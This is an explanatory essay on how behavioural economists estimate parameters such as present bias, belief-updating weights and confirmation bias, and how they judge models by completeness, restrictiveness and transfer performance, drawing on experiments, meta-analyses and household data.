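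In *Meta-Analysis of Present-Bias Estimation Using Convex Time Budgets*, Imai, Rutter and Camerer (2019) combined 220 estimates from 28 articles. All came from experiments in which people divided money or work between an earlier and a later date, at several rates of exchange. In their preferred analysis, which accounts for some studies supplying several estimates, the average β is 0.95 overall, 0.98 for money and 0.88 for effort. An alternative that gives more weight to the most precise estimates puts the overall average at 0.99.

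Imai and colleagues also found signs that researchers had reported estimates of β below 1 more readily than other estimates. Most of their corrections for this leave β near 1 for money and between 0.90 and 0.93 for effort. But one correction raises the effort estimate to 0.99, and only nine studies measured effort, so the average for effort is less certain than it looks.

*A Meta-Analysis of Quasi-Hyperbolic Discounting* (Cheung, Tymula and Wang, 2025) is a larger analysis, covering 86 studies and including other methods and rewards. After correcting for selective reporting, it puts the average β at 0.94 for money and 0.75 for everything else, with a 95 per cent range of 0.64 to 0.86 for the latter. Present bias is weaker for effort than for things people consume. Because 0.75 is also the threshold for the task that takes 6 units of effort and yields 8 of benefit, even with 86 studies we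 can't say whether an average person would do it.

### Households that save and borrow at once

Economists have also inferred β from decisions about work and money outside the laboratory. *Estimating Discount Functions with Consumption Choices over the Lifecycle* (Laibson, Lee and colleagues, 2007, revised 2023) starts from a puzzle about American households whose head finished high school but not college. Most of these households carry credit-card debt from month to month, including about two-thirds of those aged 51 to 60. Yet the indebted households in that age group also have wealth worth about four times the average income for their age.

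Laibson and colleagues assumed that card debt costs 12 per cent a year after inflation, while assets such as housing earn 5 per cent. Suppose a dollar is equally useful to a household in every year. If β is 1 and δ is 0.96 a year, spending a borrowed dollar now means repaying $1.12 next year, which counts as 0.96 × 1.12 = 1.08, so the household should not borrow. If β is 0.5 and δ is 0.99, the same repayment counts as only 0.55, so the household should borrow. But it also wants to save from next year onwards, because a dollar saved then grows to $1.05 a year later, which counts as 0.99 × 1.05 = 1.04 against the dollar set aside. A low β can therefore explain why households carry card debt, and a high δ can explain why they also build up wealth.

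The full model also includes uncertain incomes, children, retirement and assets that are hard to sell. Laibson and colleagues chose the parameters that best reproduced sixteen averages for debt and wealth in four age groups, and got a β of 0.50 and a δ of 0.99. The margin of error for β is wide, from about 0.25 to 0.75. The estimate has also changed with the model. An earlier version by Tobacman, Laibson and Repetto reported a short-run discount rate of 40 per cent a year, which implies a β of about 0.7.

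The estimate of β depends heavily on the interest rate on card debt. When Laibson and colleagues assumed a rate of 6 per cent instead of 12, β came out close to 1. Households that can borrow at little more than their assets earn may sensibly use a card to get through a bad year instead of selling a house. So anyone who accepts a β of 0.50 must also accept that these households pay about 12 per cent.

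### Why the estimates differ

| Choices | β |
|---|---|
| Dates of payments, average of experiments (Imai and colleagues) | 0.98 |
| Dates of tedious work, average of experiments (Imai and colleagues) | 0.88 |
| Rewards other than money, average of studies (Cheung and colleagues) | 0.75 |
| Saving and debt, college-educated households (Laibson and colleagues) | 0.83 |
| Saving and debt, households with high school only (Laibson and colleagues) | 0.50 |

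Estimates based on payments probably measure present bias poorly. Discounting applies to when people enjoy or suffer something, not to when they receive money. Someone with savings who can have 100 today or 110 next month should take the 110, whatever her β, because she can spend 100 from her savings today and replace it later. In *Present Bias*, O'Donoghue and Rabin conclude that such choices reveal time preferences only when people are short of cash, which they think is unlikely in most experiments. Participants should then usually choose the most valuable payments, but many don't, and nobody is sure how they are choosing. Laibson and colleagues cite a study of a representative sample in which the average β for money was near 1, but people with a lower β had saved less for retirement. As with loss aversion, the estimates seem more reliable for ranking people than for measuring how biased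 they are.

Studies also differ in what they count as "now". Imai and colleagues found more present bias about money when participants got the early payment by the end of the session than when it came later that day. *How Soon is Now*, an experiment with 494 people in Kenya, tested this by paying some of them straight after the session and others at the close of business, and found present bias when payment was immediate. Many experiments also make consequences uncertain, because only one of a participant's choices, picked at random, counts. Reddinger (2025) gave workers a choice about real tasks that was certain to count, and found far greater present bias. Experiments with delayed or uncertain consequences may therefore underestimate β's effect on ordinary temptations.

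Household models can err in the opposite direction, because they treat a long period as a single "now". Suppose filling in a form takes effort worth 6 and saves 1 a day from the next day on. A naive person puts it off until tomorrow if 6 is more than β × (6 + 1), which means β is below 0.86. If she does this every day for a month, an economist with only monthly data will see someone who gave up savings of 30 to delay the effort. To explain that as a single decision, he needs a β below 6/(6 + 30), or 0.17. O'Donoghue and Rabin warn that a β estimated this way would badly predict a simple choice between now and a month from now. The household model uses periods of a year, but its β of 0.50 comes from borrowing, not from tasks like the form, and the size of any such error in that estimate is unknown.

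Some of the gap also reflects who took part. Laibson and colleagues list effort experiments with college students that gave values between 0.82 and 0.89. Their own estimate is similar for college-educated households, at 0.83, but only 0.27 for people who never finished high school. Less educated people may be more impatient, but they may also face emergencies and borrowing costs that the model gets wrong. Estimates differ even among payday borrowers, for whom one team estimated a β of 0.50 and another between 0.74 and 0.83.

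So these numbers measure different things. The payment experiments mostly measure how people handle money, and the household estimates combine present bias with whatever else makes people borrow. The effort experiments come closest to measuring β as the equation defines it, but an economist who applied their 0.88 to a year of household spending would be changing what counts as "now".

### Paying not to go to the gym

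In a 2006 study, Stefano DellaVigna and Ulrike Malmendier looked at members of three American health clubs. Members who paid a flat fee of more than $70 a month went about four times a month, so each visit cost them over $17, although a ten-visit pass would have cost them $10 a visit. Members on monthly contracts, which renewed automatically, were also more likely to stay beyond a year than those who had signed up for a year.

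Naive present bias would explain both facts. The effort of a visit is immediate and the benefit comes later, so people overestimate how often they will go, and they keep putting off the chore of cancelling. A sophisticated person might also choose the flat fee, because making each visit free would encourage her to exercise, but she would not wrongly expect to cancel promptly.

The size of β matters because people in a survey expected to go about 9.5 times a month, more than twice as often as members actually went. Suppose a visit brings a later benefit of 10, and the effort on any given day is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 30. A naive person expects to go whenever the effort is below 10 but goes only when it is below 10β, so her actual visits are β times the number she expected. With the β of 0.88 from effort experiments, someone who expected 9.5 visits would make 8.4. For her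 to make only about 4.2 visits, β would have to be 0.44.

This rough calculation depends on the assumed spread of effort, but it suggests that present bias of the size found in experiments would explain only part of the error. DellaVigna and Malmendier's main alternative is that people overestimate how efficient they will be, for example by expecting more free time than they will have. People may also join when they feel keen on exercise and wrongly assume that the feeling will last, which economists call projection bias. Like naive present bias, both alternatives predict too few visits. But a fine for missing a session would help someone who keeps putting exercise off, while someone who has no time would still miss the session and pay the fine.

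## How far have errors of judgement been put into equations?

Loss aversion and present bias affect how people value outcomes, while other biases affect what they believe. Biases in belief matter most when people have to judge evidence or an argument, as jurors do, or as raters do when they decide which of two answers is correct.

### Grether's equation

Suppose 10 per cent of cars of a certain model have a faulty gearbox. One of them comes into a garage with a rattle, which is nine times as common in cars with the fault as in cars without it. Out of 100 cars of this model, 10 have the fault and 90 don't. If 9 of the 10 rattle, then so do 9 of the 90, and half of the 18 rattling cars have the fault. The mechanic should therefore put the chance of a fault at 50 per cent.

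Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief, gives the same answer using odds. The odds of something are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it isn't. Before hearing the rattle, the mechanic should put the odds of a fault at 1/9. He then multiplies them by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times as common the rattle is when the fault is present as when it is absent. Here the ratio is 9, so the new odds are 1, which is a probability of 50 per cent.

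In 1980 the economist David Grether published an experiment based on a more general version of this rule:

log posterior odds = c × log likelihood ratio + d × log prior odds

The prior odds are the odds before the evidence, and the posterior odds are the odds after it. The parameter c measures how much a person uses the evidence, and d measures how much she uses the prior odds, or base rate. The equation becomes Bayes' rule when both are 1, which makes it a portable extension in Rabin's sense. A value below 1 means she uses the corresponding information too little.

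Take two mechanics, Dora with a c of 0.8 and a d of 0.6, and Emil with a c of 0.6 and a d of 0.8. Without the logarithms, their posterior odds after the rattle are

Dora: 9^0.8 × (1/9)^0.6 = 9^0.2 = 1.55, or 61 per cent

Emil: 9^0.6 × (1/9)^0.8 = 9^−0.2 = 0.64, or 39 per cent

Dora and Emil both underuse the evidence and the base rate, yet Dora's answer is too high and Emil's is too low. If a course taught Emil to use base rates fully, raising his d to 1, his answer would fall to 29 per cent and his error would grow. A third mechanic whose c and d were both 0.7 would answer exactly 50 per cent, because his two errors would cancel out.

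One answer therefore can't reveal a person's c or d. Benjamin (2018), in *Errors in Probabilistic Reasoning and Judgment Biases*, points out that two kinds of question can separate them. d has no effect when the prior probability is 50 per cent, and c has no effect when the evidence is irrelevant.

| Prior probability | Likelihood ratio | Correct answer | Dora | Emil |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 9 | 90% | 85% | 79% |
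| 10% | 1 | 10% | 21% | 15% |
| 10% | 9 | 50% | 61% | 39% |

### What people do with urns and cards

Psychologists began to measure these errors in the 1960s. One of them, Ward Edwards, described two urns, one with 70 per cent red chips and 30 per cent blue, and the other the reverse. Someone picks an urn at random and draws eight red chips and four blue ones from it. Most people put the chance that it is the mostly red urn at 70 to 80 per cent, but the correct answer is 97 per cent. Their answers imply a c between 0.25 and 0.41.

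Benjamin combined the results of 16 papers that used problems of this kind. When people saw all the chips at once, c averaged 0.20 and d averaged 0.60. In the experiments that paid people for accuracy, the averages were 0.38 for c and 0.43 for d. In eight papers where people revised their beliefs after each new piece of evidence, the averages were higher, at 0.53 for c and 0.88 for d, but the estimates of c ranged from 0.25 to 1.23. On average, then, people underuse both the evidence and the base rate.

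Benjamin uses c and d only to describe people's answers and does not treat them as fixed parameters, because c varies with the question. Kahneman and Tversky showed this with two decks of cards. Two-thirds of the cards in deck A carried one letter and the rest another, while deck B had the opposite mix. They told people how many cards of each kind had come from an unknown deck:

| Cards favouring A and B | Correct answer for A | Median answer | Implied c |
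|---|---|---|---|
| 4 and 2 | 80% | 68% | 0.54 |
| 8 and 4 | 94% | 70% | 0.31 |
| 40 and 20 | 99.9999% | 70% | 0.06 |

People went by the proportion of cards and ignored their number. Other experiments found the same pattern in a weaker form. With a single chip or card, c averages 0.70, or 0.86 when participants are paid.

We cannot tell from these averages how a typical mechanic would judge the rattling car. The first pair, 0.20 and 0.60, gives an answer of 29 per cent, and the pair from experiments with payment gives 47 per cent. But a rattle is a single piece of evidence, and combining the c of 0.86 with the d of 0.43 gives 72 per cent. So we know the direction of each bias, but not whether the mechanic's answer will be too high or too low.

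### Weak evidence and strong evidence

Benjamin's finding that people usually infer too little seems to conflict with the everyday experience that people jump to conclusions. In *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021) suggest that this is because experimenters had hardly studied weak evidence. They checked more than 500 sets of questions that Benjamin had listed from 21 earlier papers, and in every set a single draw justified a belief of at least 60 per cent.

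Augenblick and his co-authors asked 500 people about two decks that were equally likely at the start. Each person saw one card and stated the chance that it came from each deck. The strength of this evidence, measured as the logarithm of the likelihood ratio, varied from almost nothing to very strong. People answered on average as if

perceived strength = 0.88 × strength^0.76

The power of 0.76 reduces differences in strength, so weak evidence seems stronger than it is and strong evidence seems weaker. One can work out the answers that the equation predicts and the c that each implies:

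| Correct answer | Predicted answer | Implied c |
|---|---|---|
| 50.5% | 51.1% | 2.3 |
| 52.5% | 53.8% | 1.5 |
| 64% | 64% | 1.0 |
| 90% | 83% | 0.7 |

The explanation, which resembles Enke and Graeber's account of cognitive uncertainty, is that people are unsure how strong the evidence is, so they move their estimate towards a typical strength. In support of this, Augenblick and colleagues found larger errors in both directions among people who did worse on a short reasoning test, and smaller errors as people gained experience with the task. When people could buy cards before guessing, they also bought too many weak ones and too few strong ones.

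The same pattern appears in markets for bets on sport and for options on American share prices. If a trader reasons correctly, the movement in her probabilities should, on average, match the fall in her uncertainty. By this test, market prices moved too much long before the outcome, when most news is weak, and too little shortly before it. Prices also reflect traders' attitudes to risk, so they are less direct evidence about beliefs than the experiment, but the traders were experienced and had real money at stake.

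This improves on a constant c because one equation covers both overreaction and underreaction. But the equation applies to single cards. If we treat Kahneman and Tversky's 40 cards against 20 as one strong piece of evidence, it predicts an answer of 99.8 per cent, while the median answer was 70 per cent. Augenblick and colleagues found in a separate test that people also react too little to the number of cards, so a general model would need at least one more parameter.

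### A model of confirmation bias

None of these equations distinguishes evidence for a person's current belief from evidence against it. In 1979 the psychologists Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper gave 24 supporters and 24 opponents of the death penalty the same mixed research on whether it deters crime. Both groups reported that their views had become more extreme.

The famous death penalty result is weaker evidence of bias than it looks. If opponents of the death penalty have good reason to think that studies favouring it tend to be dishonest, they could reasonably discount those studies, both before and during the experiment. Urn problems leave less room for such background beliefs. In a 1967 experiment, many people who already favoured one urn and then drew a single chip pointing to the other either left their belief unchanged or became more confident in it.

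*First Impressions Matter* (Rabin and Schrag, 1999) models confirmation bias with one new parameter, q. A person starts with two equally likely hypotheses and receives a series of signals. She reads a signal correctly if it supports the hypothesis she currently favours. If it contradicts that hypothesis, she misreads it as support with probability q, which is 0 for someone without the bias. She doesn't know she misreads signals, and otherwise follows Bayes' rule.

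One of their examples is a teacher who wants to know whether Marta or Bart is smarter. Suppose Marta is, and each piece of homework has a 60 per cent chance of pointing to her. If the first piece happens to point to Bart, the teacher starts to favour him. From then on, the share of homework that seems to favour Bart is

0.4 + 0.6q

since 40 per cent really does and she misreads a share q of the rest. With a q of 0.1, this is 46 per cent, so she will eventually discover her mistake. With a q of 0.25, it is 55 per cent, and more homework tends to make her surer of the wrong answer. The tipping point is a q of one-sixth. At a q of 0.25, 17.5 per cent of teachers would end up permanently convinced that Bart is smarter, however much homework they marked. If each piece had a 90 per cent chance of pointing to Marta, the tipping point would rise to 0.44.

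Someone who knew only that teachers have a confirmation bias couldn't tell whether more evidence would cure it or make it worse. The model also implies that a teacher who has only just switched from favouring Bart to favouring Marta is probably not confident enough in her new view, because until recently she was misreading signs that favoured Marta.

Researchers have produced hundreds of estimates of λ but have rarely estimated q. At least one team of economists has done so, by using people's choices in an experiment to infer how they had perceived each signal. Others have fitted a related model to the votes of experts who rank college football teams. Benjamin found only three experiments in economics that tested, in problems of this kind, whether people favour evidence for their current belief. Only the one by Gary Charness and Chetan Dave found that they did. Its participants also overreacted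 to supporting evidence, which the model can't explain because it assumes that people read such evidence correctly.

Other models explain the bias differently. Agnew, Bateman and colleagues studied how clients judge financial advisers and found that almost two-thirds of their participants chose as if they had limited memory and used unclear signals to confirm what they already believed. Bhui, in *Ambiguity and confirmation bias in reward learning*, suggests that the bias may speed up learning when outcomes are ambiguous. Liu (2024), in *Essays on Information and Non-Bayesian Beliefs*, proposes a model that also covers people who want their belief to be true. Researchers therefore have several equations for confirmation bias but little agreement about which to use or what the value of q is.

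### Explanations that fit any result

For many other biases, psychologists have only a name and a list of examples. The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer objected to such one-word explanations in *Surrogates for Theory*, an essay for the Association for Psychological Science. He argued that a word with a broad enough meaning can account for anything after the fact.

One of his examples is availability, the idea that people judge how common something is by how readily it comes to mind. Researchers have used the word to mean how many examples a person recalls, how easily the person recalls them, and how recent or vivid they are. A team that measured the first two found that they differed, and that neither was related to the judgements of frequency that availability was supposed to explain.

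Representativeness is the tendency to judge by resemblance. After several reds in a row at roulette, people expect black, which psychologists have attributed to representativeness because a mixed series looks more like chance. They have also used representativeness to explain why people expect a basketball player who has scored several times in a row to score again. If the term fits both expectations, it can't be used to predict whether people will expect a streak to end or continue.

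Gigerenzer's objection holds for verbal explanations, but an equation can sometimes meet it. Suppose a man wrongly believes that luck evens out quickly, as if each result were a ball drawn from a bag of ten, five of each kind, and not put back. After one red, he thinks the chance of black is 5/9. He also thinks that a basketball player who scores half the time has only an 8 per cent chance of scoring three times in a row (5/10 × 4/9 × 3/8), when the true figure is 12.5 per cent. Because he underestimates how often luck produces such a run, he is too quick to conclude that the player is on form. Rabin and Dimitri Vayanos showed in 2010 that a belief of this kind can lead people to expect short runs to end and long ones to continue. Their model derives both expectations from a single mistake and specifies when each should occur.

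### Models of what comes to mind

The economists Pedro Bordalo, Nicola Gennaioli and Andrei Shleifer have tried to express part of representativeness and availability in an equation. In their account, people overestimate whatever distinguishes a group from others, because it comes to mind more easily. Suppose 20 per cent of Floridians are over 65, compared with 15 per cent of all Americans. People multiply the true share of each age group by

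(share in Florida / share in the United States)^ρ

and then rescale the results so that they add up to 100 per cent. If ρ (the Greek letter rho) is 0, they get the right answer. If it is 1, they think that 26 per cent of Floridians are over 65. Benjamin reports that papers on quite different subjects have estimated similar values for the parameter, which is encouraging.

The same idea gives a formula for economic forecasts. If news raises the correct forecast of growth from 2 to 3 per cent, people with a ρ of 0.5 will expect 3.5 per cent, because they add half of the one-point rise to the correct forecast.

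Benjamin has two reservations about the theory. It often gives no guidance on which comparison group people have in mind, so the modeller has to decide. It also can't explain why people neglect base rates in simple urn problems, where they have all the numbers in front of them and memory should hardly matter. In later work on memory, Bordalo and other colleagues assume that people estimate a probability by recalling examples, and that similar but irrelevant memories interfere with recall. This is much closer to a theory of availability than the word alone, because researchers can vary what people have seen and predict how their estimates will change.

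Works in Progress' *We don’t have a hundred biases, we have the wrong model* (2022) favours another approach, which starts from the mind's limited capacity. The article criticises behavioural economists for collecting some 200 departures from a model of rational choice that nobody believes, and compares these to the corrections astronomers once added to keep the sun and planets circling the earth. It describes an account of availability by Falk Lieder, Ming Hsu and Tom Griffiths, in which people can consider only a few of a decision's possible outcomes. Suppose a plan has a 1 per cent chance of disaster, and someone imagines ten outcomes at random. She will miss the disaster about nine times in ten. If disasters are ten times as likely to come to mind, she will miss it only about a third of the time. But if she then judges the risk by how often she thought of it, she will put it at 10 per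 cent on average, instead of 1.

Resource-rational models assume that people make the best use of limited time and memory. They predict that people will overestimate the probability of extreme outcomes more than that of equally rare but unremarkable ones, which the word "availability" alone does not imply. But to predict the size of the overestimate, a modeller has to know how many outcomes a person considers.

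### Anchoring and framing

In 1974 Tversky and Kahneman described an experiment with a wheel rigged to stop at 10 or 65. After spinning it, they asked people whether African countries made up more or less than that percentage of the United Nations' members, and then asked them to estimate the percentage. The median estimate was 25% for people who had seen 10 and 45% for those who had seen 65, an effect psychologists call anchoring.

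One can measure anchoring by dividing the difference between the estimates by the difference between the anchors, which gives 20/55, or 0.36. But this is an effect size rather than a parameter, so it doesn't predict how the estimates would change if people knew more about the United Nations or had longer to think.

Lieder, Griffiths and others have proposed a resource-rational model that does make such predictions. In the model, a person starts from the anchor and adjusts her estimate step by step, stopping when another step is not worth the effort. Suppose the anchor is 10, she would answer 50 if she thought for long enough, and each step halves the remaining gap. The first step brings her 20 closer, the second 10, the third 5 and the fourth 2.5. If a step is worth the effort only when it brings her more than 4 closer, she stops after three steps and answers 45. If she is in a hurry and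 a step must bring her more than 8 closer, she stops after two and answers 40, so the bias doubles from 5 to 10.

Their experiments supported the direction of this prediction. People stayed closer to the anchor when they were penalised for taking time, and moved further away when they were penalised for errors. The model therefore shows what the size of the bias depends on. But using it in a new task requires knowing the penalty for each step and the size of the step, and researchers have no standard values for either.

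Prospect theory partly models framing, the effect of describing the same options in different words. It lacks a rule that predicts from the wording which outcomes people will regard as gains and which as losses. Gigerenzer has a point when he objects to explanations in which one wording simply makes the answer more "salient", since that is what needs explaining.

### Do people believe what they want to believe?

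Motivated reasoning, or believing what one would like to be true, can easily be added to Grether's equation by using a higher c for good news than for bad. Markus Möbius and colleagues estimated both values of c by giving people an intelligence test and then a series of hints about whether they had scored in the top half. Each hint was right 75 per cent of the time. The estimates were 0.27 for good news and 0.17 for bad.

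Someone who starts at 50 per cent should move to 75 after one favourable hint and to 25 after one unfavourable hint. With these values of c, she moves to 57 or 45. She reacts more to the favourable hint, but her larger error is that she reacts far too little to both.

Later experiments have not settled even the direction of the effect. Benjamin reviews 11 from economics, of which three found a stronger reaction to good news, three found a stronger reaction to bad news (one of them only when people stood to lose money), and five found no difference. Psychologists have mostly found that people react more strongly to good news. In their usual experiment, people estimate their risk of misfortunes such as car theft and then learn the average risk. But whether the average is good news depends on a person's first estimate, so people who get good news may differ in other ways from those who get bad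 news.

Theorists have nevertheless worked out why people might reason like this. Möbius and colleagues assume that people enjoy optimistic beliefs but make worse decisions because of them, so they benefit from discounting bad news somewhat. *Wishful Thinking* presents another formal model, in which people become overconfident and interpret information to fit what they already believe. These models are precise enough to test, but economists have no sound basis for choosing how much more weight to give good news than bad until experimenters can predict when good news will count for more.

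## How well do the models predict behaviour in new situations?

A model with estimated parameters makes definite predictions, but they may be wrong. Economists judge such models by three properties. Completeness is the share of the predictable variation in behaviour that the model captures. Restrictiveness is how badly the model fits made-up behaviour. This matters because a model that can fit almost any behaviour would fit real data well even if it were wrong. Transfer performance is how well the model predicts behaviour in one setting with parameters estimated in another.

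### Completeness

No model predicts choices perfectly, because different people answer the same question differently. An accuracy of 55 per cent would be impressive for someone predicting whether a share price will rise, but terrible for an astronomer. Fudenberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring the Completeness of Theories*, therefore compare a model's error with that of a naive guess and with the lowest error anyone could achieve using the same information:

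completeness = (naive error − model's error) / (naive error − lowest achievable error)

In one of their data sets, 179 students in Zurich valued 50 gambles by naming the guaranteed sum they found as attractive as each. The naive guess is that people value a gamble at its average payoff, and the average squared error of this guess was 103.81. Prospect theory reduced it to 67.38. To estimate the lowest achievable error, Fudenberg and colleagues predicted each answer from the average of other answers about the same gamble, which gave 65.58. The completeness of prospect theory is therefore

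(103.81 − 67.38) / (103.81 − 65.58) = 36.43 / 38.23 = 95 per cent

The standard model, with a curve for the value of money but no probability weights, reached only 11 per cent.

They also tested the cognitive hierarchy model, in which players reason a limited number of steps ahead, on games with three options per player. In 359 games where no option was plainly worse than another, random guessing would be wrong two-thirds of the time, the model was wrong 49 per cent of the time, and the lowest achievable error rate was 41 per cent. That makes the model 68 per cent complete. It was 97 per cent complete in games where one option was by far the best against an opponent who chooses at random. But in every game the model predicted the choice of a player who reasons one step ahead, so the further steps did not change its predictions.

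The models did worst at predicting how people imitate chance. Participants made up sequences of eight coin flips, and the models predicted the last flip from the first seven. People switch between heads and tails too often, and a model by Rabin and Vayanos expresses this finding as an equation. It gets the direction of the bias right, but its completeness was only 14 per cent according to the table of results (the paper's introduction gives 24). Predictions based only on the number of heads in the first seven flips reached 59 per cent.

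A high score can still leave more to discover, because the lowest achievable error depends on what the researcher knows. When Fudenberg and colleagues sorted people into three groups by their answers to five other gambles, the lowest achievable error fell from about 66 to 55. Each Zurich gamble offered only gains or only losses, so the data contain no information about λ, the loss-aversion parameter, and the version of prospect theory that scored 95 per cent leaves it out. The score therefore supports the theory's account of how people weight probabilities, but not any particular value of λ.

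### Restrictiveness

A model can fit well because it is right or because it would fit almost anything. To tell these apart, Fudenberg, Gao and Liang (2020), in *How Flexible is that Functional Form?*, fitted models to invented data. They generated 100 sets of random valuations for the 25 Zurich gambles that offered gains, requiring only that each valuation lay between the gamble's two prizes and that a better gamble never got a lower value than a worse one. For each set, they divided the model's error by the error of the naive guess. The average of these ratios is the model's restrictiveness, which is 0 for a model that fits everything and 1 for a model that never improves on the naive guess.

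Prospect theory with three parameters scored 0.29, so on average it removed 71 per cent of the naive error from answers that no human had given. Its 95 per cent on real answers is still better than that, but much less impressive than it first looked. Versions with fewer parameters rule out more:

| Parameters in the model | Completeness | Restrictiveness |
|---|---|---|
| Value curve only | 18% | 0.81 |
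| Value curve and one for probability weights | 84% | 0.43 |
| Two for probability weights, no value curve | 91% | 0.49 |
| All three | 95% | 0.29 |

The version without a value curve beats the other two-parameter version on both measures. Adding the curve raises its completeness by four points and makes it much more flexible. For these gambles, how people treat probabilities seems to matter far more than how they value money.

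The cognitive hierarchy model is the opposite case, with a restrictiveness of 0.92. It was only 44 per cent complete at predicting the share of people who choose each option, which is harder than predicting the most common choice. A simpler model did better on both measures, with 73 per cent completeness and a restrictiveness of 0.93. It assumes that everyone responds as if their opponent chose at random, but that people make mistakes, especially when those mistakes barely lower their payoff. Adding more steps of reasoning to this model made it more flexible but hardly more accurate.

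The value of τ, the average number of steps, depends on the equation, as λ does. In these fits, the plain model gave 0.5 and the version with slips gave 1.4. Camerer and colleagues had recommended 1.5 for new games.

Restrictiveness measures how well a theory meets Meehl's demand that it rule out plausible results, but the score depends on which results the researcher counts as plausible. When Fudenberg, Gao and Liang made small changes to how they drew the random valuations, prospect theory's score ranged from 0.17 to 0.41, and with three-prize gambles it was 0.50. *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models* (2025) compares models on completeness and restrictiveness and finds that the more complete models tend to be less restrictive.

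Both measures also let the researcher pick the best parameter values after seeing the data. *Comparing the Empirical Content of Economic Theories* (2026) extends them to theories that specify in advance how likely each value is. Such a theory scores lower if it gives much weight to values that predict badly. The extended measures are closer to the situation of someone who has no data of her own and has to use a published estimate.

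### Transfer

Andrews, Fudenberg and colleagues (2022), in *The Transfer Performance of Economic Models*, tested how well fitted models predict other people's valuations of other gambles. They collected valuations of two-outcome gambles from 44 groups of participants, fitted each model to one group's answers and used it unchanged to predict another's. They compared the standard model and prospect theory with two flexible machine-learning methods. One was a random forest, which averages the predictions of many branching sets of yes-or-no questions about a gamble's prizes and probabilities.

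When the methods predicted further answers from the group they had been fitted to, the flexible ones had slightly lower errors in 38 of the 44 groups. Prospect theory's error was on average 1.06 times that of the random forest. When the methods predicted answers from a new group, the economic models did better. The random forest sometimes did as well as prospect theory, but its worst predictions were much less accurate. Andrews and colleagues divided each error by the lowest error any method achieved when fitted to the new group itself. In nine out of ten pairs of groups, this ratio was between 1.02 and 2.62 for prospect theory and between 1.02 and 6.42 for the random forest.

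In one of their examples, the only observation is that people value an even chance of 10 or nothing at 3. An economist can fit this with a value curve of about x^0.58, while a machine-learning method built from yes-or-no questions simply predicts 3 for every gamble. People value a second gamble, which offers a 10 per cent chance of 20 and otherwise 10, at 11. The economist's curve predicts almost 11, because it relates the value of any gamble to its prizes and probabilities. The machine-learning method still predicts 3, although the worst possible outcome is 10.

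The structure of the economic models helps more with new questions than with new people. Thirty of the groups came from a study of 30 countries in which nearly everyone valued the same 27 gambles, and for these groups the flexible methods transferred about as well as the economic models. The economic models' advantage was largest when every gamble in the training group had the same pair of prizes. According to a simple rule fitted to the results, the random forest's error was 5.5 times prospect theory's in those cases and 1.4 times otherwise.

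This is good evidence for Rabin's view that a model should use a few general quantities, such as prizes and probabilities. But an error 2.6 times the achievable minimum is large, and all the groups did much the same task. The economic models' advantage also shrank when the methods were trained on three groups instead of one, so a flexible method trained on hundreds of different tasks might lose less accuracy on a new one.

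### Eighteen ways to get people to press keys

A harder test is to take parameters from gambles and savings and apply them to work. For *What Motivates Effort?*, DellaVigna and Pope (2017) recruited 9,861 online workers to press the "a" and "b" keys alternately for ten minutes. Everyone received a dollar, and each alternation scored a point. The task had 18 versions, which differed mainly in the wording of one paragraph in the instructions, according to a VoxEU column.

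DellaVigna and Pope assumed that people work until the effort of another point outweighs what it is worth to them. In one version of their model,

effort = ((m + p) / k)^(1/g)

where p is the extra pay per 100 points, m is the worth of any other reason to work, and k and g describe how costly effort is and how steeply the cost rises. They estimated m, k and g from three versions of the task, which paid nothing, 1 cent and 10 cents per 100 points. The 1-cent rate raised effort by 33 per cent, and the 10-cent rate raised it by another 7 per cent.

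These figures imply that m is tiny, so paying ten times as much always multiplies effort by about 1.07. If the rate falls from 1 cent to 0.1 cent, effort should be 1.33/1.07 = 1.24 times what it is without extra pay. In a version that paid 0.1 cent, effort was 24 per cent higher, as predicted. The model also predicted effort at 4 cents very well.

Before looking at the results of the other 15 versions, DellaVigna and Pope showed academic experts the three benchmark results and asked them to forecast the rest. Of the 314 experts they contacted, 208 forecast all 15.

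| Version of the task | Result | Experts' forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 cent per 100 points | 24% more effort than without extra pay | Such low pay would crowd out 12% of effort |
| Comparison with other workers, or a message that the task matters | 15–21% more effort than without extra pay | Close, and in the right order |
| 1 or 10 cents per 100 points to charity | The same effort at both rates | More effort at 10 cents |
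| Money as a gift, with no conditions | A small increase | Effort 7% too high |
| Payment two or four weeks later | Less effort, β near 1 but imprecise | β of 0.76 |
| Bonus that workers lose if they score too little | Somewhat more effort than for an equal gain, but not significantly | As much effort as for twice the gain |
| Bonus paid only with some probability | Less effort than for a certain bonus of equal average value | Less effort, but not by enough |

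The psychological messages had sizeable effects, but none raised effort as much as paying even 0.1 cent. The largest effect, a 21 per cent rise in effort, is what the equation predicts for a payment of about 0.04 cents per 100 points. A message worth so little made a visible difference only because workers responded strongly to the first fraction of a cent and hardly at all to the next nine cents. The same message might do much less in a job where m is already large.

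Parameters estimated in other settings predicted the workers' effort with mixed success. Prospect theory's probability weights imply that a small chance of a bonus should motivate people more than a certain bonus of equal average value, but it motivated them less. With the 1992 value curve, the workers' effort implies that they underweighted small probabilities, and only an implausible curve would reverse that conclusion. The effect of loss framing was roughly consistent with a λ of 2, though the margin of error was wide. The estimate of β near 1 doesn't rule out considerable present bias, and it is based on the timing of payments, which is a poor way to measure β.

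The experts made their largest mistake about trivial payments, which many expected to make people less willing to work. The simple model of effort predicted the result correctly without any psychological parameter. DellaVigna and Pope found that behavioural economists, other economists and psychologists made similar forecasts despite their different training.

The experts' forecasts were nevertheless more accurate than predictions based on the published literature. For eight of the comparisons, DellaVigna and Pope found similar experiments in 42 papers and averaged their effects, measured as Cohen's d. These averages missed the results by more than twice as much as the experts' average forecasts, and giving more weight to often-cited papers made the predictions worse. The averages may have predicted poorly because effect sizes depend on the task and the participants, though the literature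 may also be biased towards striking results.

### Machines that search for a better theory

In all these studies, the researchers chose the equations themselves. In *Using large-scale experiments and machine learning to discover theories of human decision-making*, Peterson, Bourgin and colleagues (2021) used neural networks to search for an equation. Their experiment was then the largest on risky choice, with about 13,000 problems in which people chose between two gambles. An unrestricted network could learn to predict these choices, but nobody could easily extract a theory from it.

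They therefore kept part of an existing theory and let the network learn the rest. Prospect theory, for example, multiplies the value of each prize by a weight for its probability, and assumes a specific formula for the value and another for the weight. A network can keep the multiplication but replace the two formulas with curves learned from the data. If the learned curves predict only slightly better than the formulas, the formulas were good enough. If predictions improve a lot when the network also drops the multiplication, something is wrong with the theory's structure.

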